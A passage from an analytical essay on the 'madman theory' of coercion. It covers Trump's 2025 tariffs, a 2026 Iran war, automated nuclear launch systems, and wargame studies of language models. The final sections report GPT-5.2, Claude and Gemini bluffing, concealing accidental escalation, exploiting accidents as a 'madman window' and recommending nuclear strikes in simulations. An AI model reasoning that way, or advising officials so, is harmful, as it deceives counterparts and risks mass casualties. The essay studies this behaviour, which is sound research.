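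The evidence about leaders who start disputes is weaker. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes were started by a leader with a strong reputation for madness. The harmful effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years instead of using the previous year's. The apparent benefit of a slight reputation, 35 per cent against 42, is not statistically significant for all states together, but it is when the state starting the dispute holds less than about 40 per cent of the pair's combined military capabilities.

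That exception fits her explanation, which is again about reassurance. A target risks little by conceding to a weak state with a slightly odd leader, because the weak state can't do much with the concession later. The exception doesn't help the leaders most likely to try the strategy, such as an American president facing a smaller country. It is also the part that the correction changed most, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

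Leaders don't acquire reputations at random, a problem that experiments can avoid. Survey experiments typically give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same situation and compare their answers. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) used five survey experiments and found clearer support for the Madman Theory than most earlier research had. Perceived madness brought limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant drawbacks at home, which could offset some of the gain.

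His results are compatible with McManus's. An experimenter can just tell respondents that a leader is mad, whereas a real leader has to persuade people of it. The respondents, unlike neighboring countries, also don't have to deal with him afterwards. The domestic costs matter abroad too, as Responsible Statecraft argues about President Trump's trade war. If voters dislike the strategy, foreigners may doubt that the leader has the political support to keep up his threats.

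### The tariffs of 2025

Trump has openly valued unpredictability since before he took office, and the tariffs of his second term are a recent example. On 2 April 2025 he announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. A week later, after markets fell sharply, he paused most of the increases for 90 days but raised the tariffs on China. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defended the approach as "strategic uncertainty", a term he attributed to game theory.

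Several governments made concessions. Britain agreed in May to let in more American beef and ethanol and accepted a 10 per cent tariff on most of its exports. In July the European Union accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its goods, after Trump threatened 30, and did not retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June after he broke off trade talks over it. China responded with tariffs and with restrictions on rare-earth minerals, which American manufacturers need. By the end of October the two countries had agreed a truce in which both made concessions.

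All of these governments were dealing with the same erratic president, so his behaviour alone can't explain why their responses differed. Dependence on the United States explains it better. Canada sends most of its exports there, and European governments also rely on American military protection, while China could do serious damage in return. Seitz and Talmadge likewise credit Trump's successes largely to American economic strength. His unpredictability may still have won him somewhat better terms than a calm president would have got from the same threats, but there is no comparable case to test this against.

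The episode also shows their three problems fairly clearly. Trump's retreat in April suggested that he did care about costs, and some people on Wall Street began using the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". He justified his measures against Canada by citing its defence spending, drug smuggling and unfair trade, so Ottawa couldn't easily tell which concession would satisfy him. Concessions didn't protect Canada much either. Trump had negotiated the current North American trade agreement himself, in his first term, and in October 2025 he raised tariffs on Canada again because an Ontario-funded advertising campaign had annoyed him.

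### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. They carried out hundreds of strikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and five days later, after talks failed, the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

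NOTUS's *Trump's Iran Strategy Tests the Limits of the 'Madman Theory'* recounts that Trump's statements during these months ranged from a threat that "a whole civilization will die" to praise for diplomacy. In June he called off strikes planned for that same evening, saying that Iran's highest leaders had approved the discussions. Iran Herald's *Netanyahu not warned in advance* reported, citing the news site Axios, that the Israeli prime minister learned of the cancellation only when it became public.

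On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported the terms that American officials read to journalists. Under these terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, the strait would reopen, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The United States also lifted its blockade.

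The uranium clause was a real concession, but months of bombing and a blockade could have produced it under any president. Reopening the strait only restored what had existed before the war. Washington was also under pressure, and Trump said he had moved to sign because he "didn't want to see economic catastrophe". Wendy Sherman, who had helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement that Trump later abandoned, told NOTUS that the madman approach had proved "toothless" and that he had accepted a bad deal. She is not a neutral judge of his diplomacy, but his own explanation supports her on one point, that he was sensitive to costs.

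Sina Toossi, an analyst at the Center for International Policy, told NOTUS that Iran had learned to treat Trump's unpredictability as a tactic. He said it paid attention to tangible signs of what Trump wanted and gave little weight to his language. It had noticed that using up American weapons didn't move Trump but raising petrol prices did. A senior White House official defended Trump's comments by saying that nobody would "have to read between the lines". Such clarity would be good in a negotiator, but it is the opposite of strategic uncertainty.

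Iran had little reason to doubt that Trump would use force. It had more reason to doubt that an agreement would protect it, because the United States had also joined an Israeli attack in June 2025, again during negotiations. In the formula above, *c* was high. A calm government that attacked during talks would have had the same trouble convincing Iran that an agreement would protect it, so the problem doesn't come purely from seeming mad.

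The memorandum did not last. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. That day, Trump threatened more strikes and then said he didn't expect the war to resume, according to Reuters' *Trump cools Iran war talk, casts doubt on deal* (2026). The United States restored its blockade on 14 July. In August, the two sides were still deadlocked, according to Reuters' *Iran Says No Progress On Reviving Interim Peace Deal With US* (2026). In November, after Trump's party lost control of Congress, Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported his clearest indication yet that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting.

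About three weeks later he reversed himself. On 1 December he told reporters that the United States was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", and Xinhua's *Trump says US no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) described the negotiations as stalled. CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement as Middle East tensions* (2026) reported that Iranian officials were threatening to respond to the blockade and that Iran's military had announced new tanker explosions in the strait. Trump may have been finished with talks or trying to get better terms. If Iran's leaders now discount most of what he says, they could also dismiss a warning that he intends to carry out.

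## Is a threat more believable when a machine decides?

Iran's leaders could discount what Trump said because he was free to change his mind and often did. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to a computer that launches weapons when its sensors detect a particular event. Pauly and McDermott insisted that a leader must still choose to use nuclear weapons, but they made an exception for cases where a doomsday machine already exists.

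A machine that decides whether to launch could help a threatener through commitment or through chance. A leader who sees enemy aircraft cross his red line may hold back because he fears retaliation. A computer won't hold back for that reason unless somebody programs it to, so a target that doubts the leader's nerve may still believe the threat. This kind of commitment works best if the machine never makes a mistake. The threat can also work through chance if the machine might misread a radar signal and launch when nobody has crossed any line, because both sides then run a risk for as long as it is on.

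Writers often merge automatic threats with threats that leave something to chance. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) uses Schelling's little black box to illustrate both an automatic response that leaves no doubt about the threatener's will and a device that could start a war on any given day. He presents these as a rationalist and a psychological view of automation, but they describe different machines.

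The formula for a threatener who may attack even if the target complies shows why the difference matters. The table uses made-up risks and the usual target, which gains 1 by defying the threat and loses 199 in the disaster.

| Who or what decides | Risk if the target complies | Risk if it defies | Risk needed to deter it | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who would never launch | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | No |
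| A reliable machine | 0 | 100% | 0.5% | Yes |
| A faulty machine, equally dangerous at all times | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | No |
| A faulty machine, more dangerous in a confrontation | 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% | Yes |

The machine's errors help the threatener only if defiance makes them more likely or if the threatener switches the machine off once the target gives in. Defiance might make errors more likely because there are more aircraft in the air for the radar to misread.

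### Somebody still has to switch it on

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction*, a research note in *International Organization*, that automation can make a threat more believable by committing a leader to carry it out. They compare automation to throwing the steering wheel out of the car. They think it commits a leader more firmly than delegation to officers does, because an officer must still decide to fire.

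People still have to design the machine, turn it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it, so Powell's question about who would choose disaster applies to the decision to turn it on. In the earlier worked example, a threat of certain disaster was worth making only if fewer than 1 in 201 targets would defy it. A leader in that position should turn on a reliable doomsday machine only if he is more than 99.5 per cent sure that the other side will comply. The target can work this out too, and may doubt that the leader is so confident.

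It is still easier to believe that a leader would turn on the machine than that he would order a launch, because he can turn it on hoping nothing will happen. But if he can turn it off after the target defies him, the target can expect him to do so, and the machine doesn't make his threat more believable.

A reliable machine also needs an exact trigger, and the other side can stay just short of it. If the machine responds only to missiles and strike aircraft, the other side can send infantry and artillery. A machine that sometimes responds by mistake when forces come close to its trigger would make these smaller steps dangerous too, so a less reliable machine could deter more kinds of action.

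The nearest real example is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system that automated only part of the decision to launch and may still be active in some form. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its communications link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation after an American strike had killed the leaders, but most people would have expected retaliation anyway if anyone survived to order it. Moscow also kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it does not show whether automation makes a threat more believable.

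### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz had no historical record to study, so they ran three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he keeps control of the launch decision, while in the other he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

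The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

| | Study 1: 800 citizens, September 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
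| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |

In the first study, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Still, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's treaty obligation to defend Estonia and to some respondents' suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

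In the first study, respondents read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might be too strong, since a real system could well have an override, so they removed it from the second study. Respondents still thought an automated threat more likely to lead to nuclear use, but the drop in their support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. The possibility of an override may have weakened the threat, which would fit the argument about the off switch. But the estimated effect was still in the same direction, and the difference between the two studies could easily be due to chance.

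Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an automated threat to hurt Russia politically by making the British public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. In the first study, it had none of these effects compared with an ordinary nuclear threat, possibly because opinion was already so hostile that it had little room to change. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also compares the automated threat with an ambiguous one that never mentions nuclear weapons. Compared with that threat, the automated one did have all three effects. Much of the political harm to Russia therefore seems to come from making an explicit nuclear threat at all.

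The public's answers do not separate the effect of commitment from the effect of chance. Anyone who expects a faulty machine to fire when NATO has done nothing should also expect it to fire when NATO attacks, so fear of malfunction could account for much of the 12.3-point increase. The two increases in the first study are also almost the same size. If automation makes nuclear use 12 points more likely when NATO defies the threat and 13 points more likely when it complies, defiance adds about as much risk as it did without automation, and a respondent who followed the formula would have little additional reason to comply.

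Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might persuade the target to back down. That fear should work if backing down removes the danger, but NATO complies with this threat by not attacking, and Putin doesn't promise to switch the system off in return. An experiment could test commitment alone by describing a machine with a flawless record and no override. It could test chance alone by leaving the decision with Putin but giving him an unreliable warning system.

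### Why did the MPs back down?

Automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line, although on average they did not think it made deliberate or accidental nuclear use more likely. Neither commitment nor chance, at least as the survey measured them, can explain this effect.

One of Schwartz and Horowitz's two explanations is that the MPs may have made the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it for the automated one, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God even if he probably doesn't exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. The comparison doesn't fit very well. If the possible loss is so large that any real chance of it justifies backing down, a 39 per cent chance should have made the MPs back down from both threats.

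Being unsure of a probability also doesn't make disaster more likely on average. An MP who is certain that the risk is 39 per cent and an MP who thinks it is equally likely to be 19 or 59 per cent give a nuclear strike the same overall chance. The explanation works only if people dislike unknown odds for their own sake. Many do, as Ellsberg showed in a 1961 paper about bets on coloured balls. There is also a simpler possibility, because the survey asked only about the chance that Russia would use *at least one* nuclear weapon. MPs might think a first strike equally likely either way but expect a computer to be harder to stop afterwards.

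Their other explanation is that automation makes backing down easier to defend. An MP could tell voters that Britain had faced something unprecedented, instead of admitting that Putin had frightened the government with a familiar threat. Johnson similarly suggests that a danger outside both leaders' control is less of a test of wills, so stepping back does less harm to their reputations. If that is right, automation reduces the target's resolve without changing how much danger it sees. In the earlier example of critical risk, the side that minded yielding less would accept a risk of only 2 per cent instead of 5.

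This explanation fits the MPs' answers better because it can be true even if they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. An experiment could test it by telling some MPs that the public would never learn that the threat was automated. If MPs mainly wanted an excuse, the effect should shrink in that group.

The result is also fragile, because nine per cent of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. To get more data from such a small sample, Schwartz and Horowitz showed every MP both versions in random order, whereas each citizen saw only one. MPs could therefore see what the researchers were comparing, and some may have felt they ought to treat the two threats differently. Randomising the order doesn't prevent this. Schwartz and Horowitz also accept that finding no effect on perceived likelihood suggests that governments have only a limited incentive to automate.

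### Would a real target believe it?

Respondents in all three studies read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would rarely have such clear information. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give three reasons why a government might doubt that an enemy had automated its launch system. Leaders don't like to give up control over important decisions. A state is very unlikely to show an enemy its launch system's source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation gives a state leverage, the state has a reason to pretend it has automated its weapons and avoid the risk of actually doing so.

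Schwartz and Horowitz also give reasons why a target might believe the claim. Recent progress in AI makes such a system technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may be desperate enough to try it, and a dictator who distrusts his generals may prefer a computer. A public announcement puts the leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may support the claim. They add that their results suggest the target doesn't need to be certain that the system exists, and that a reasonable chance may be enough. But they didn't test this, because they told everyone that the system was on. If a target thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is on, and otherwise treats the threat as an ordinary one, the 12-point increase shrinks to 3.

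Finding out about an override would be even harder. A spy might learn that engineers had installed the system and that Putin had activated it, but not whether he had kept a private way to stop it. Schelling's box avoided this problem because the Russians could see that nobody could stop the wheel. Software is much harder to inspect, and its owner can change it after the inspectors leave.

Schwartz and Horowitz call their effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest", and they don't recommend automation. They want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat. They also think better-protected retaliatory forces would give states less reason to automate, since a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the strongest defensive motive to automate.

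### Risks that nobody intends

AI can also affect the danger in a crisis even if no government lets it control a launch. Johnson argues that faster warfare, floods of information, disinformation and closely connected systems will add chance to future crises. Leaders will have less time to notice that an opponent is holding back, or to show that they are holding back themselves. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that commanders under pressure may receive a computer-generated menu of options that leaves out the most creative ones. They may also trust the machine's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that speakers at a forum before a United Nations conference in late 2026 also warned about the loss of time.

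This is a kind of chance, but it may not give anyone leverage. Johnson notes that leaders tend to overestimate how much they control. A risk they don't notice can't make them back down. In the model that Powell credits to Nalebuff, a faster-rising risk doesn't make a crisis more dangerous overall, because both sides quit sooner, but they have to know how fast the risk is rising. Suppose two governments think a confrontation carries a 0.2 per cent risk of disaster each day, but faster weapons have raised the true figure to 0.6 per cent. If they hold out for ten days, they will think the total risk was about 2 per cent when it was nearly 6 per cent.

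Johnson concludes that the dangers of using chance in this way outweigh any likely gain in bargaining. He says his argument is mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts, a large majority of whom thought technologies like AI increase the risk of unintended escalation. The survey reflects informed opinion but doesn't measure how large the increase is.

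Other researchers expect AI to make crises more stable. If it can process warning data faster and more accurately, leaders will have more time to judge whether an attack is real and decide how to respond. It could also find weaknesses in a country's own command system before an enemy does. Schwartz and Horowitz, who summarise this case without fully endorsing it, note that better data processing would help less against an adversary with a small arsenal, because a small arsenal produces less data. Engineers also have very little real data on nuclear war to train such a system on.

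A more accurate warning system produces fewer false alarms, but automation bias can lead officers to believe more of those that remain. Suppose a new system produces half as many false alarms as the old one, but officers trust it more and accept 10 per cent of its false alarms as real instead of 2 per cent. The number of false alarms that get past the officers is then two and a half times what it was. If the officers stay as sceptical as before, the number halves. The extra time that better warning provides may not last either, because Johnson expects the same technology to speed up the fighting. Better warning is most likely to steady a crisis if governments use the extra minutes to think instead of planning to respond faster.

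### What governments have agreed

No treaty prohibits a state from automating nuclear launch. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea but have made no formal commitments to renounce it, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs. The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly said that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them.

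Sources disagree about whether Russia, the country in the experiments, has made such a pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it has not. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* counts it among the five recognised nuclear powers that have affirmed the principle, and says that India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The association calls this a "broad but loose consensus" and notes that the wording varies, so the sources may disagree about how explicit a statement has to be to count as a pledge.

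The nuclear powers have been less willing to support a common text. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that none of the nuclear weapons states voted in favour. A government can support human control and still reject a resolution tied to disarmament, so these votes don't necessarily contradict earlier pledges.

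Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He didn't mention nuclear weapons specifically, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

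A state that keeps a promise of human control cannot have a machine that launches by itself, so it cannot use automation as a commitment. Other states would find it very hard to check that the promise was being kept, for much the same reasons that a state making a threat would find it hard to prove that its machine was on. The promise does much less to remove chance, because a person with four minutes to decide and a computer that reports a wrong result with high confidence is still formally in control. The Arms Control Association argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not sufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means and cannot hold each other to it. Even Dead Hand might count as having a human in the loop, because the final decision to launch belonged to an officer in a bunker.

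## Do today's AI models use chance or feigned madness in a crisis?

Even when humans control a nuclear launch, officials may ask a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, how an opponent will react or which options to consider. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in simulated crises to see how the models reason about nuclear threats.

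Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One player led State Alpha, which has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other led State Beta, which has the larger army. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then produced a public signal of its intentions and an actual move. The signal didn't have to match the move, so a model could bluff.

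The models chose their moves from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". Payne scores the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

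Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the lowest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the simulation could replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The simulation told that model about the accident but showed its opponent only the more aggressive action.

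### Accidents that nobody admitted

This rule puts something like Schelling's slope into the game, because a player who takes a nuclear step may escalate further than it meant to. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent), on 46 turns. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and at most 42 more could have come on final turns, so accidents affected roughly 15 to 17 per cent of nuclear-level actions, close to the highest of the three rates. The models therefore seem to have usually rated the risk of miscalculation as high and taken the nuclear step anyway.

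Some of the models' reasoning is close to Schelling's. In one game, Claude wrote that it must show that "challenging the hegemon carries unacceptable nuclear risks", even if this meant accepting dangerous escalation. In another, it used only conventional attacks because nuclear signals might lead to miscalculation.

GPT-5.2 had the two worst accidents, both against Gemini. In one game it chose a final warning before a strategic strike, 950 on Payne's scale. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation raised both to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Any accident at 950 would have done that, because 1,000 is the next rung up, but from 725 it took a jump of three rungs, the most the rule allows. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in the tournament, and it did so once.

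In the attack that began at 725, GPT-5.2 chose exactly what it had signalled, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne records the 1,000 as GPT-5.2's action and presents the attack as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. If his other figures also use the actions that resulted from accidents, some of what he counts as deception was accidental.

No model ever told its opponent that an action had been accidental, although the simulation prompted the models to consider doing so. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate moves. Payne calls this a textbook case of blaming someone's character for what circumstances caused, but the opponents had good reason to be suspicious. When Claude acted above 500 on the scale, it went beyond what it had signalled 60 per cent of the time. Accidents should affect no more than about 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions, so most of these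 mismatches must have been intentional.

A player using Schelling's method would want to admit an accident, to show the opponent that it had lost control once and could lose it again until one side backed down. The opponent might not believe it. By keeping quiet, the models gave up this leverage and left their opponents to draw conclusions about the models' character.

The models saw accidents as an opportunity. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it now had a "'madman' window" because its opponent might expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more risk-prone than it was, and planned to use this impression to secure its gains. Claude thought an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, though in another game it worried that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose. So the models used chance mainly to support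 a madman strategy. They did so only after accidents had happened, because the simulation imposed the accidents and none of the 30 options let a player build a chance mechanism.

The game also lacks the shared disaster that Schelling's threat depends on, in which neither side could expect to gain by losing control. Its rules count a game as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Payne describes Gemini as annihilated in both games in which GPT-5.2's attack got out of hand, so the side that lost control came out ahead.

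### The model that played the madman

The table shows how the three models compared. The wins exclude the games they played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Turns on which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Moves that matched its signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings of its recent signals as not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

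Gemini wrote in one game, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It tried both of the ways Ellsberg described to be convincingly mad. Usually it was erratic, but near the deadline of a game that GPT-5.2 went on to win, it talked as a leader who doesn't mind disaster might. It threatened the other side's cities and declared that the two states would "either win together or perish together".

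Gemini's record is weak evidence against feigning madness. It won the fewest games, four of 12, but a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer about one time in five. Gemini split its six games with GPT-5.2 evenly. It fell behind because it lost five of its six games to Claude, which also used unpredictability, but half as often.

Payne thinks Claude succeeded because it was selective about when it exceeded its signals. At low stakes its moves matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, and it went beyond them mostly once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini exceeded its signals at every level, so its opponents never learned when to trust it. This difference resembles McManus's distinction between leaders who seem extreme about one issue and leaders who seem extreme about everything, but a dozen games per model are too few to show that the distinction explains the results.

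The larger problem is that Payne's instructions suggested the idea. They described Beta's leader as unpredictable and cunning, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado" and a reputation for keeping adversaries guessing. When Gemini called its "'intuitive with bravado' style" a tool, it was quoting those instructions. On its first turn as Beta, before it had done anything to earn a reputation, Claude wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the other side guessing.

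The briefing also affected opponents. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as a leader given to erratic gestures, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. That description closely follows the intelligence report on Beta that Payne supplied to whichever model played Alpha, although Payne says the models' descriptions of one another emerged by themselves.

He responds that every model played both sides and kept its own style in each role. This supports his claim that the models differ, since they all worked from the same briefs. It doesn't show how often the models would have feigned madness without any mention of an unpredictable leader.

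The remarks about accidents are better evidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were playing Alpha when they wrote about seeming like madmen, and Alpha's brief describes a cautious, deliberative president. GPT-5.2's remark also means the zero in the table can't be exact, although one of its roughly 280 turns would round to zero.

Even these remarks probably come partly from the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the available writing on nuclear strategy focuses heavily on coercion. Schelling and Kahn explored the logic of threats at length, while far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war or accept losing a conventional one. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and the models are trained on those statements too. A model that writes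 "madman" after an accident may simply be matching the situation to one in the literature. That would still matter to a government that asked it for advice. But as Panda and Reddie argue, such games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave.

### Did the threats work?

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. When tactical nuclear weapons were actually used, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time according to Payne's main text, but 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) according to his appendix. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led to de-escalation in 27 per cent of cases (77 of 285). No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing badly.

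Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but he counts a threat as successful only when the opponent steps down on the next turn, which is a better measure of compellence. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. By his measure, each signal answered with the same signal would be a failure, though the game as a whole looks much more like successful deterrence. The 25 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often players stepped down after a conventional move. Nuclear threats could have helped a little, done nothing or made matters worse.

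The rules also discouraged retreat. A side that answered with a lower rung than its opponent's lost territory at once, while one that matched its opponent lost none. Some scenarios added to the pressure, including one which stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "The side that hesitates faces total annihilation."

GPT-5.2 responded most strongly to deadlines. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of one contest, its reasoning described using nuclear weapons as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat".

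Leo Keay found a similar pattern in more concrete scenarios, including an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he reports that a side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival was at stake, and usually kept their use limited. His tabletop exercises with human players produced similar results. But he also gave the model material on doctrine and past wargames, which may partly explain the similarity.

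### How much depends on the set-up?

Payne found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, which led others to expect the same. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and were surprised when the AI players found ways out of the crisis. The players did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they began using nuclear weapons after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

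League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, not from the models' dispositions. Their evidence is limited because they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. An earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), gives their suggestion some support. Models in its geopolitical scenarios chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions, although in a sports scenario they took the equivalent gamble 85.6 per cent of the time when they faced a loss.

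Two papers from August 2026 tested larger numbers of models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a named country should do in a range of situations, 76 of them about escalation. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose a nuclear option in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers.

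The models' choices differed greatly depending on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent of the time when advising the United States. This may reflect real differences in doctrine, and some models cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States, so the effect of the country seems to depend on the test.

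Wording had a smaller effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) found that one framing made all eight of their models more escalatory in a simulated dispute over Greenland.

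Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision, the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. According to the instructions, their leaders expected to win and the other side could not retaliate. Launching therefore guaranteed victory, though in some versions the model's side was already far ahead and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched at least 83 per cent of the time in every version.

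Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, and its choice depended on language. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was ahead (13 per cent compared with 53 per cent), but it always launched in French.

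Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. Given the same English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt lowered the rate from 93 to 80 per cent, which could easily be chance. A Claude model had translated the prompts, so their wording might differ subtly between languages, but that can't explain the gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in Japanese, because both groups of runs used the same English prompt. When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet wrote more often about civilian deaths and moral costs, which the prompt never mentioned.

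GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single question about a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Final move, told to win, no retaliation possible | 100% of runs in English |

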